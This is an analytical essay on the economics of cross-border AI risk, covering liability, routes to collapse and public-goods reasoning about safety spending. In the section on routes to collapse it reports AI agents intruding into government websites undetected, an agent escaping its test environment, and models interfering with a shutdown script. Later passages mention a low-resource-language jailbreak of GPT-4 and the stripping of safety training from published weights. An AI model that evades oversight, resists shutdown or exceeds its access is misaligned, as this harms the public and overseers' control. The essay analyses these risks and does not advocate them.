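The victims could be anyone whose photograph was online. A ban in Indonesia kept Indonesians from using Grok, but it couldn't stop a user in another country from making a sexualised image of an Indonesian woman. An opinion article in Geopolitical Monitor calls this a failure of infrastructure, since governments were willing to act but had no channel for acting together. That reading is fair, and it is uncomfortable because countries failed to act together even on sexualised images of children, which hardly anybody defends. National responses did have some effect, because the company gave way where the law was clear. If enough countries passed the same law, the gaps between them would shrink without a treaty.

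### Who pays when harm crosses a border

Lawsuits are the usual way to make people pay for damage they do to strangers. A victim of foreign AI must work out which system caused the harm and which company in the supply chain was at fault. They must then find a court with authority over that company, argue over which country's law applies, and possibly persuade a second country to enforce the judgment. Tran finds this hard even in the small case of the Australian mayor, who never went through with his claim. A larger test is under way in Canada, where British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

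Tran draws possible remedies from older fields such as nuclear power and vaccines. One is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does even if nobody can prove carelessness. Another is channelling, which directs every claim to a single party so that victims needn't work out who in the supply chain is responsible. Countries or companies could also pay into a common fund. Tran doubts that taxpayers should insure a private technology that does not clearly produce public goods. Tran does not propose a particular institution, because rivalry between states makes a binding agreement unlikely.

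Liability works best where somebody can count the victims and the losses. Insurers are already trying out policies for chatbot errors. Liability works badly for catastrophes because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A firm worth $500 billion loses the same amount whether its system does $500 billion of damage or $50 trillion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger disaster. A universal collapse might also leave no courts to hear the claims.

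### From one country to every country

The 2026 incidents were national or cross-border harms, and the victims recovered quickly from the break-ins. Universal collapse would take several more steps. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that each step needs its own evidence, because proof that AI can cause serious harm does not prove that the harm would spread or that nobody could stop it. They also distinguish human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A temporary harm can be universal too, since a worldwide breakdown that took fifty years to repair would reach every country.

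Writers usually describe three routes. The one that has drawn most attention in 2026 is loss of control:

1. AI systems do things that their developers did not want. This has happened many times.
2. They do them on other people's computers, and the developer doesn't notice for a while. This has happened too. OpenAI's agents also got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an independent laboratory, Transluce, found the intrusions before OpenAI did, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*.
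3. They keep going when people try to stop them. The evidence here is thin. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported that some models had interfered with a script meant to switch them off, but it had set up the situation as an experiment. California says that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment on 20 September and ran for two more hours after the company detected it. That delay came from slow human reviewers, and nobody has claimed that the agent resisted.
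4. They gain so much control over money, computers, weapons or officials that governments cannot take it back, even together. This is conjecture.
5. Countries that had banned such systems lose control as well. This is also conjecture, though it would probably follow from the fourth step.

A slower version could happen without a break-in if governments and companies hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until people no longer have the skills or institutions to take the decisions back. This delegation has already begun. No one knows whether it could become irreversible, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the power to revise such arrangements.

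For AI to contribute to the release of an engineered pathogen, someone would have to want to make one or handle one carelessly, get useful help from AI, succeed in the laboratory, and release it by design or by accident. There is evidence of the early steps. *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a report in which Anthropic documented five cases of researchers using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Some of them had bypassed access controls and hidden their activity, but nobody knows whether they intended to build a weapon. According to Geopolitical Monitor, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, found that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had a high potential for misuse.

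There is no publicly known case of anyone releasing a pathogen made with AI's help. COVID-19 showed that such a pathogen could spread around the world, but the idea that it would cause society to collapse is much more speculative. Grey and Segerie note that the Black Death killed a third of Europe and the 1918 influenza killed between 50 and 100 million people, and that societies recovered from both. A designed pathogen might be worse than either, but nobody has shown that it would be.

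The economist Tabarrok would prepare by monitoring wastewater for new diseases and developing vaccines in advance. He admits that he recommended both measures before AI was his reason for them. This strengthens the proposal, because the same defences would work against a natural pandemic and a country could pay for them without first settling the argument about AI. Safeguards on one company's models do less, because a determined user can turn to a model whose weights are public.

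The third route is a cascading failure, in which one system breaks down and brings down others that depend on it. Many countries would have to rely on the same software or few AI models, and a fault or an attack would have to disable them. The failure would then have to spread to electricity, payments and food supplies, and repairs would have to fail because the repair crews needed the systems that were down. The early steps have happened without AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. Most of the computers were working again within a week. No modern failure of shared infrastructure has reached the last step, in which repairs fail because they depend on the broken systems.

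Ordinary precautions also break up cascades. The Australian Cyber Security Centre reported in April 2026 that an AI model had often stalled and needed a human expert's help when a network was divided into separate parts, especially when office computers were separated from the machinery that runs plants and utilities. Models have improved since then, so this finding may not last.

### Would it end civilisation?

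In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at around 10%. The GZERO Media column that reported this argued that AI would cause crises, some of them deadly, through hackers, weapons researchers and the occasional runaway system, but that there was no apparent route from these "crisis risks" to the end of civilisation. Pressed for details, Coxon suggested a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure.

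The column is right that the middle of the story is missing. If a route to collapse has five steps, and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole route has a probability of about 3%. If each step has one chance in five, the probability falls to about one in 3,000. People who are frightened by the first step often forget to multiply the probabilities. But the steps are not independent. A system that can escape one safeguard is more likely to escape the next, and a government that misses an early warning may well miss a later one. There are also several routes, and each adds to the total probability. Collapse is therefore more likely than the simple multiplication suggests, though nobody can say by how much.

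The column also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a company may profit from describing its product as almost all-powerful. Dong made a related argument about who gains from defining the risk. The profit motive is a good reason to discount what executives say. It is a weaker reason to doubt an engineer who resigns over the danger, and it has no bearing on whether an agent broke into a government website. The printing press, radio and television also caused panics, but they did not act by themselves on other people's computers. Any list of past false alarms is also limited to technologies that people survived.

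More break-ins of the kind seen in 2026 would not settle this dispute, because both sides expect them. Evidence that AI systems resist shutdown outside experiments would strengthen the case for taking collapse seriously, and repeated proof that people can quickly detect and stop runaway systems would weaken it. Even the column proposes an independent international body for AI, modelled on a central bank, to deal with the crises. The disagreement matters more for what a country can do alone. National defences are not enough if collapse is possible, but if the worst AI can cause is a series of cross-border crises, good defences will handle much of the harm, and countries will need one another mainly for warnings and rules on developers.

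### Pandemics and AI compared

AI differs most from pandemics in who gains from the dangerous activity. Hardly anyone profits from an outbreak. Some profitable activities, such as long-distance travel and intensive farming, make outbreaks more likely, but governments can limit them in an emergency and allow them again afterwards. With AI, the risk comes from the product itself. The companies that build more capable systems earn money from them, their home countries hope for military and economic advantage, and users abroad benefit too.

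| | Pandemics | AI incidents of 2026 | Universal collapse through loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | People fall ill and die, and others can count them, though a government may hide the first cases | Grok's images were public; the Medicare breach went unnoticed for months | Possibly low until late, above all if control slips away gradually |
| Attribution | Laboratories can identify a pathogen in days, but its origin may stay in dispute | Fairly easy once OpenAI searched its own records; hard for the victims alone | Uncertain, since many companies and governments may have contributed |
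| Repetition | Outbreaks recur, so governments can revise their rules | Frequent and mostly minor, so there is room to learn | Probably no second chance |
| Self-protection | Border controls, vaccines and hospitals help, at a cost | Repairing websites and banning a service help in part | No reliable protection for one country alone |
| Who gains from the risky activity | Travellers, traders and farmers; almost nobody gains from the outbreak itself | Developers and their customers, while outsiders bear some of the harm | Developers and leading states gain beforehand; everyone loses afterwards |

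## How much protection one country will pay for

No country can shield itself alone from a universal collapse, but a rich country can pay for work that makes one less likely, such as research on controlling AI systems. Economists have a rule for how much of this work the world should do, and a government that looks after only its own citizens will usually fund much less.

### When to stop paying

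Each buyer of an ordinary good can choose how much to buy. One person buys bread until another loaf is worth less to them than it costs, and a neighbour may buy more or less. With a public good, everybody shares the same amount, so the value of another unit is its worth to all of them together.

Samuelson, building on some 75 years of work by Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers, wrote this as an equation. Let B₁ be what one more unit of protection is worth to country 1, B₂ what it is worth to country 2, and so on for all n countries, and let C be what that unit costs. If each further unit does less good than the one before, the world should keep adding protection until

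B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ = C

Country 1, if it counts only its own benefit, stops much earlier, where

B₁ = C

Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls the first condition the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, provided that taxes do not distort the economy. Real taxes discourage some work and investment, so protection costs a country more than the money spent on it, and the best amount of protection is usually somewhat smaller than the condition implies.

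The world can't easily find this point by asking each government what protection is worth to it. Samuelson saw that when people's payments depend on the benefit they report, each has a selfish reason to understate that benefit.

### A worked example

Suppose the world is worth 1,000 units and a collapse would destroy all of it. A measure that costs 4 units would cut the chance of collapse by one percentage point. The expected gain is 1% of 1,000, or 10 units, which is more than the cost, so the world should go ahead.

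If protection is worth 10 to the world and costs 4, a country that holds 25% of the world's wealth gains only 2.5 from it. That country refuses to pay, even if its government fully understands the danger, and so does every smaller country. A coalition would pay if it held more than 40% of the world's wealth, because its share of the benefit would then exceed the cost.

The United States produces roughly 25% of world output and China roughly 17%. On this crude measure they would gain 2.5 and 1.7, and their combined gain of 4.2 would just exceed the cost of 4. But a treaty that split the cost equally would fail, because China would pay 2 to gain 1.7. The United States would have to pay at least 2.3, and China would have an incentive to understate its gain. The rest of the world would gain 5.8 without paying anything.

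Now suppose the same measure cuts the chance of collapse by two points. The world gains 20 and the 25% country gains 5, so that country will pay the full cost of 4 by itself. Olson called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it. Smallpox eradication was an example, because the United States could expect its savings to soon exceed the campaign's whole cost.

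A privileged group gets some protection without any agreement, but usually too little. Suppose there are four measures, each costing 4, whose effects add up:

| Cut in the chance of collapse | Gain to the world | Gain to the 25% country | Worth it for the world? | Worth it for that country alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 point | 10 | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 points | 5 | 1.25 | Yes | No |
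| 0.3 points | 3 | 0.75 | No | No |

The world should spend 12, which would cut the risk by 3.5 points, but the 25% country spends 4 and cuts it by 2 points. Smaller countries contribute nothing because they see that it will act anyway. Olson described this as a tendency for the small to exploit the great.

### What a government leaves out

So far the 25% country has counted everything it would lose in a collapse, but many governments count less. If a ministry deals only with national harms, a measure that only reduces the risk of universal collapse is worth nothing to it, so it will turn down even the two-point measure.

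The same habit can help when a measure has two benefits. Suppose the one-point measure also prevents break-ins at government agencies, which is worth 2 to the 25% country. That country's total gain is then 4.5, and it pays for the measure without any treaty. Shulman and Thornley use this argument for pandemics in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year. That is more than the precautions they recommend would cost, even without counting the benefit of preventing worse pandemics.

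Governments also leave out people who are not yet born. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk*, calls protection against existential catastrophe a "pan-generational" public good. Even a world state that could tax everybody alive would capture only a small part of the benefit, because most of it would go to later generations. Suppose future lives add 9,000 to the 1,000 in the example. A measure that costs 4 and cuts the chance of collapse by 0.05 percentage points is then worth 5 to all generations but only 0.5 to the living, so a world government acting for the living would refuse it. Even a treaty that brought reluctant countries into a coalition couldn't collect money from future generations.

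This argument rests on a moral premise many people reject, that it is a great loss if future people never come to exist. Shulman and Thornley also object that it would require governments to cut pensions and health care for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would soon remove any government that tried. They propose that governments instead spend what living citizens are willing to give for the sake of the future. Five dollars a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion, which they think is enough to build large refuges where survivors could start to rebuild.

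### Two estimates of what protection is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, leaves future generations out of his main calculation and still arrives at very large sums. He starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on saving one life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. He also points to COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

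His main case makes four assumptions:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The people deciding care only about their own lives.

Under these assumptions the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the risk without spending is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Adding one future generation as large as the present one triples what is at stake but raises the best level only to 29.5%, because each further dollar removes less risk.

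Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact right number. The simulations also don't show how likely a collapse is, because Jones chose the range of risks, from 0% to 2%.

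Jones models society as one representative person, so nobody in the model can free ride, but his equation can still be used to estimate how much free riding would matter. If the GDP in the model is the whole world's and people everywhere are equally rich, a country with a quarter of the world economy that acts while the others do nothing gets a quarter as much safety from each per cent of its income as the world would get by acting together. With Jones's other numbers unchanged, its best spending drops from 15.8% of its GDP to about 1.5%, and a country with less than about 24% of the world economy would spend nothing. If the GDP in the model is American, the United States could achieve the full effect with its own money, and its best spending would be 15.8% even if it acted alone. Jones does not say whether he means world or American GDP, though most of his figures are American. The case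 for one country acting alone therefore depends heavily on how much safety its own money can buy, which nobody has measured.

Shulman and Thornley ask how much the American government should pay, for its own citizens' sake, to prevent a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least five billion people. Using published judgements about AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1.85%. They propose a package of precautions against all three that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points.

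The world has fewer than nine billion people, so each American has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Lowering its likelihood by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley treat the whole benefit as arriving after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, because governments value later benefits less than immediate ones. This leaves $646 billion, including $517 billion in benefits to Americans already alive. The package passes a cost-benefit test on either figure, even though both exclude benefits to people in other countries.

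They also describe a measure that would lower the risk by the same 0.1 points but cost $1 trillion. The United States would gain only $646 billion from it, too little to justify paying for it alone, but a group of countries sharing the cost would gain more than they spent. This is the same situation as the one-point measure in the worked example, with dollar figures.

The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This is a judgement, and they say a full defence would need more space. AI accounts for only a small part of the package, at most $10 billion, so the total is a poor guide to AI spending alone. But on their other figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one chance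 in 65,000. People who think government research can help at all will probably accept that it could do this, though those who expect safety research mostly to make AI more powerful may not.

### Can a greater danger weaken the incentive?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who see extinction coming may do less to prevent it. Prevention requires sacrifices now for the sake of later years, and people care less about years they may not live to see. The chance that anybody will be alive in 50 years is about 61% if the annual risk of extinction is 1%, but about 8% if it is 5%.

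Let m be the yearly chance that a person dies of ordinary causes and M the yearly chance that everyone dies. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M), so both risks make them impatient in the same way. If the population is constant, someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves multiplies it by (1 − M) alone, since children replace those who die. Caring about descendants does not offset M, because extinction leaves none.

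This result differs from Jones's, in which the best level of spending rises with the risk, because the two models treat risk differently. In Jones's model, spending removes part of the danger, so it removes more when the danger is greater. Growiec and Prettner hold M fixed and infer the effect on prevention from the rise in impatience.

The worked example shows how both can be right. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that something else will destroy the world whatever anyone does. The one-point measure then saves only 5 on average. The two-point measure, which the 25% country was ready to buy alone, is now worth only 2.5 to it, so it refuses. People have less reason to reduce one danger when another, which they cannot reduce, may kill them anyway. Growiec and Prettner allow that people who believe a measure will work can approve it and become more patient at the same time.

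The paradox is therefore mostly about fatalism, but fatalism can occur when the danger comes from several countries. A government that expects a foreign laboratory to cause a collapse whatever it does itself has less reason to pay for safety in its own laboratories. A believable promise from the other country could restore that reason.

### Why governments spend less than their own interest justifies

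If Shulman and Thornley are right, free riding can't fully explain why countries under-protect. It explains why the United States would turn down their $1 trillion measure, but not why it would turn down a package that benefits Americans by more than it costs. When they wrote, they estimated that under $100 million a year was being spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, less than a tenth of the $1 billion a year their package would allow.

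Free riding may still explain part of the gap. Two countries that would each pay for protection alone may each wait for the other to go first. Both estimates also count only money spent on protection. If the most effective measure is to build frontier AI more slowly, a country that does so loses profits and perhaps military advantage to its rivals, and those losses could be far larger than any research budget. Free riding therefore explains the lack of such restraint better than the lack of inexpensive research.

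Short horizons probably explain much of the rest. The two-point measure is worth 5 to the 25% country, but if that benefit is spread evenly over ten years, a government that looks no further than a four-year term counts only 2 and refuses. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, compared with the 5% or so that economists usually assume for whole economies. At 33%, Shulman and Thornley's $1.27 trillion shrinks to about $73 billion, less than a fifth of the package's cost. Voters add to the problem because they rarely notice a disaster that didn't happen. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for disaster relief but not for disaster preparation, although preparation saved far more money.

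Disbelief is another reason countries under-protect. Growiec and Prettner think governments behave as if M were about zero because humanity has never died out, though that record is weak evidence, since only survivors could observe it. According to Bostrom, people's moral feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, especially when the number is very large.

Some disbelief, however, rests on argument. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, grants that an AI system might be far stronger than humans and care nothing for them, but doubts that it would destroy them. Rival systems might have to treat people tolerably to keep them from leaving. A single dominant system might take only part of what people produce each year, as a sensible tyrant does, so that they keep producing. Even a system with no long-term stake in people might pay in advance for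 goods they would not otherwise make. Thompson argues that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the system nor escape it, and that the system cares little about the future.

If Thompson is right, a collapse might destroy, say, 30% of the world's value instead of all of it. The one-point measure would then be worth 3, and even the world as a whole should refuse to pay 4 for it. But the argument holds only if people make something useful to the system that it can't produce more cheaply itself, which may not be true of a system that can build its own factories. Humanity would still be under the control of a machine that takes whatever it chooses, which most people would count as a catastrophe. The argument also doesn't cover an engineered pathogen.

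Lobbying matters too, and Olson's reasoning applies within countries as well as between them. The net gain from Shulman and Thornley's package is $246 billion, or about $750 for each American over ten years. That is too little for most people to campaign for, especially when they would get it anyway if others campaigned. An AI company that expects a new rule to cost it billions has a much stronger reason to hire lobbyists. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose AI rules they considered too restrictive. One of their arguments was that a patchwork of state laws would help China overtake the United States. They may sincerely believe this, and politicians find it hard to dismiss because a country that restrains its own companies can't be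 sure that others will do the same.

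## How national efforts combine: the best, the weakest and the total

The worked examples of what one country will pay rest on the assumption that efforts add up, so that a unit of protection does the same good whoever buys it. This is true of some measures but far from true of others. Suppose a hundred households live behind a river dike and each looks after the stretch beside its own garden. The water comes in at the lowest stretch, so a household that builds its stretch a metre higher than the rest has wasted its money. If the households only need a flood warning, one person watching the river is enough.

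### Three rules

Economists traditionally treated the supply of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Let x₁, x₂, … xₙ be the efforts of n countries and G the protection they all receive.

- Best shot: G = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ), the largest single effort
- Weakest link: G = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ), the smallest single effort
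- Total effort: G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 4 and 1.

| Rule | Protection for all three | Gain if the 9 becomes 10 | Gain if the 4 becomes 5 | Gain if the 1 becomes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total effort | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hirshleifer found that countries fall short of the ideal amount by less under the weakest-link rule than under the total-effort rule, and by more under the best-shot rule. The weakest-link rule leaves these three countries with the least protection, but raising that protection is also expensive because every country has to do more at once.

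Suppose there are ten identical countries, a unit of effort costs 4, and a unit of protection is worth 3 to each country. Under the total-effort rule, one country's unit of effort would bring the world a benefit of 30 for a cost of 4, but no country will pay 4 to gain 3. Under the weakest-link rule, all ten countries must add a unit of effort to get the same protection. That costs 40 for a benefit of 30, so it isn't worthwhile for the world or for any one country. If protection is worth 5 to each country, the world gains 50 for 40, and each country gains 5 for 4 provided that the others do their part. In both weakest-link cases, each country's interest matches the common interest. Under the best-shot rule, a single country has to make the whole effort, and small contributions from the others add nothing.

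Experiments support this. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play all three games, making their choices one after another, and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

### Who acts and who waits

The economist Scott Barrett applied the rules to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). An asteroid heading for Earth is the standard example of a best-shot problem. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* argues that if the collision were 25 years away, one country would pay for the deflection alone, because it would be saving its own people.

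This is much more hopeful than Hirshleifer's result, and the difference is the cost. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett describes projects that are worth their whole cost to one country, as in Olson's privileged group. The United States had enough reason to want a polio vaccine, an American charity paid for the research, and the rest of the world used the result. Vaccines for tropical diseases had no such sponsor, because the rich countries that could develop them didn't need them.

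When no single country gains enough to provide the good alone, the few countries able to pay can agree to share the cost, as in the 1953 treaty that set up CERN, the European physics laboratory. Other countries free ride, which does little harm once the good exists. Hirshleifer's pessimism applies better to goods that can always be improved a little, such as research, because a country acting alone stops once its own benefit from further improvement no longer covers the cost.

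With a weakest-link good, a country that slackens lowers its own protection too, so it gains little from free riding. Barrett argues that once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, since it could then stop vaccinating. The problem is countries that cannot do their part. According to the Resources article, the world probably could not have eradicated smallpox in the 2000s, because Somalia, where the last natural case occurred, no longer had a government able to help. Money and technical help for the country lagging behind do more good here than penalties, and a treaty that some states decline to join may achieve nothing. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that in a milder version, where the smallest effort counts most but the others count too, self-enforcing agreements can make everyone better off. Each party does better by keeping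 such an agreement than by leaving it.

With total-effort goods, such as a stable climate, every country has a reason to do a little for its own benefit and leave the rest to others. Barrett adds that when one country does more, others may respond by doing less, and polluting industries may move to countries without rules. These goods need the most demanding agreements, with payments or penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

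### Safety research as a best shot

Published research on AI safety comes closest to the best-shot rule. If one laboratory publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, every other laboratory can use it, and the less reliable methods it replaces no longer matter. The same holds for a good test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

But nobody knows in advance which team will succeed. If three independent teams each have a 20% chance of finding the method, there is a 49% chance that at least one will, so extra attempts are valuable even though only the best result counts. Later teams also build on earlier failures, so the total-effort rule partly applies.

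A test also protects people only where developers use it. Blomquist and colleagues class the joint development of safety assessment standards as a total effort, because developers could otherwise move to countries with easier rules. It seems better to treat writing a standard and using it as separate tasks. Writing a good standard is a best shot, but using it is closer to a weakest link, since one dangerous developer who skips the test can undo the others' work. Barrett suggests that, for technology in general, once enough countries adopt something, it may be in the others' interest to adopt it too, without any enforcement. For example, if the largest buyers of AI accepted only models that had passed a certain test, developers anywhere would want to pass it.

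The countries with frontier laboratories have the strongest reason to pay for this research because they need it first, but they may neglect problems that seem to belong to other countries. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was far more likely to answer harmful requests when they used a translation program to put the requests into languages such as Zulu. Anyone with a translation program can exploit that gap, so English speakers are exposed to it too.

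Some research may be too expensive for any one country to justify. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international AI Safety Project that would give researchers computing power, engineers and access to advanced models, and attract people who don't yet work on safety. The project would publish its safety findings. To encourage countries to join, members could jointly own its commercially valuable by-products or license them cheaply. Governments and laboratories already worried about frontier AI would probably have to start it, because views of the risk differ so much around the world. These differences are a smaller obstacle for a best-shot good than for the other kinds, since a few willing countries are enough to provide it.

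Access to models is the harder condition to meet. CERN's member states could build their own particle accelerators, but private companies own most of the leading AI models and may not let an international project's staff examine them. A project that could study only weaker systems might miss the most important problems, and the best research would still happen inside the companies.

### Containment as a weakest link

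Keeping a dangerous model contained is closer to a weakest-link problem. If five companies hold models that could help someone make a pathogen, and four of them guard the weights perfectly, a thief will go to the fifth. Likewise, four well-controlled systems don't stop a fifth from escaping.

Only a developer with a dangerous model can be the weakest link, since a country without one has nothing to contain. Few developers have such models today, but the number grows as others catch up. If each has an independent 5% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 14% with three developers and 40% with ten.

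Barrett treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good and expects governments to spend too little on preventing attacks and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccine. This makes sense for each country, because it gets only part of the benefit of preventing an attack and cannot count on other countries to be as careful, but the result is bad for all of them. Australia's urgent review of its outdated government computers after the Medicare breach fits this pattern, although the government also promised rules for developers.

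The comparison with smallpox fails where developers can gain from carelessness. No country wanted to keep smallpox in circulation, but a developer that neglects containment may release a stronger model sooner. Barrett's book has a separate chapter on "mutual restraint", where states agree on what not to do. AI Impacts (2016), a post that applies Barrett's classes to the development of friendly AI, gives nuclear non-proliferation as the example. One violator can undermine restraint, just as one country that fails to control a disease can undermine eradication. But many countries want their own nuclear deterrent, so helping the countries that lag behind isn't enough. Whether containment is more like smallpox eradication or nuclear non-proliferation depends on how much rivals think they could gain by neglecting it.

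### The minimum-effort experiments

Even without any such temptation, people can fail to provide a weakest-link good. The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment on this in 1990, using students at Texas A&M University. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes what they did. In each round, 14 to 16 students privately chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each was then paid, in dollars,

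0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Nobody had a reason to free ride, because a student who dropped to 6 while the others stayed at 7 would earn $1.20 instead of $1.30. The students could not talk to one another, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest effort.

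Their first choices varied widely, then fell. Within ten rounds 72% had reached an effort of 1, which was the most common choice in every group. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% were choosing 7. After the cost was restored, choices fell again, and 84% reached 1 within five rounds, even though the groups had just seen almost everyone choose 7.

Pairs did much better. When the same two students stayed together, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the partners every round, effort varied without a clear trend.

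Choosing 7 is much riskier in a larger group. Suppose each other student is 95% likely to choose 7 and otherwise chooses 1. With one partner, choosing 7 earns $1.24 on average. With fifteen others, the chance that all of them choose 7 is only 46%, and the average falls to $0.66, less than the $0.70 guaranteed by choosing 1. In the larger group, even a student who trusts each of the others almost completely should therefore choose 1.

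Later experimenters confirmed the slide in groups as small as six, but also found ways to prevent it. Devetag and Ortmann's *When and Why?* (2006) reviewed this work and concluded that failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. Groups did better when members could announce what they intended to do, when full effort paid more or cost less, and when they had time to experiment. A group could also start small, build trust and then admit newcomers who knew its history.

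Only a few countries have frontier developers, so governments are closer to the pairs than to the large groups, and they can talk to each other. The experiments support starting with two or three states and adding others as they acquire dangerous models. But the results may not carry over to governments. Devetag and Ortmann admit that this literature has paid little attention to whether its findings hold outside the laboratory. The students also had identical payments and could learn from ten failures that did little harm, whereas governments disagree about how likely a collapse is and could not try again after one. Above all, no student earned more by letting the group down, but a government might.

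### Defence as a total effort with weak links

Defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks depends mostly on everyone's combined effort. Each repaired flaw in shared software leaves attackers with one fewer to exploit, whoever repaired it. Repairs also protect the country that pays for them, so governments fund some defence without any agreement. Countries free ride by relying on other people's repairs, and volunteers with little funding maintain many widely used programs.

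The weak links appear when patches have to be installed. A patch doesn't protect a hospital that never installs it. An attacker who can't get into a bank directly may get in through a small supplier abroad, or use hijacked computers in a badly defended country to attack a well-defended one. A sensible arrangement would therefore pay for the shared work of finding flaws and help the worst-defended networks install the patches.

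Defence against an AI-designed pathogen involves all three rules. Inventing a vaccine depends on the best single effort. Vaccination depends mostly on the total effort, since each person protected slows the spread a little. Detection depends heavily on the least-watched places, because an outbreak in a country without laboratories can spread further before anyone notices it. Drug resistance, Barrett's example, is also a weakest-link problem, because resistant germs can develop in one country where doctors misuse an antibiotic and then spread to others. Spending the whole budget on vaccine research would leave vaccination and detection undone, and so would dividing it equally among countries regardless of need.

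### How publishing a model changes the problem

These placements hold only while dangerous models stay in a few hands. If a sixth company publishes the weights of a model as dangerous as those the other five are guarding, the weakest containment effort for that level of capability falls permanently to zero, because nobody can recall the copies. Guarding the other five models still matters for their other capabilities and for stronger successors, but it no longer does much to keep this capability from people who want to misuse it.

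Protection against this misuse now depends on vaccines, monitoring and repaired software, so a weakest-link problem has become mainly a total-effort one. Six governments might have settled the earlier problem among themselves, but an agreement now has to involve every country with hospitals and computer networks, and each is tempted to leave the work to others.

Containment can still be useful when publication is likely sooner or later. If a dangerous capability stays private for two years, defenders have two years to find flaws or develop vaccines before everyone has it. The case for keeping a model's weights private is therefore strongest when defenders are using that time to prepare.

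A discovery could also make a problem easier by turning part of it from a weakest-link problem into a best-shot one. For example, if a researcher found a cheap safeguard that users could not remove from a published model, each developer's security would matter less. No such safeguard exists yet, and people routinely strip the safety training from published models by training them further.

### Safety that its owner can keep

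A good objection to treating all of this as a public-goods problem is that companies and governments can keep much of what they learn about safety to themselves. A company can use a secret method to make its model more reliable and charge more for it. A government can build a tool that protects its networks and share it only with allies. These are private or club goods, so their owners have an ordinary incentive to pay for them.

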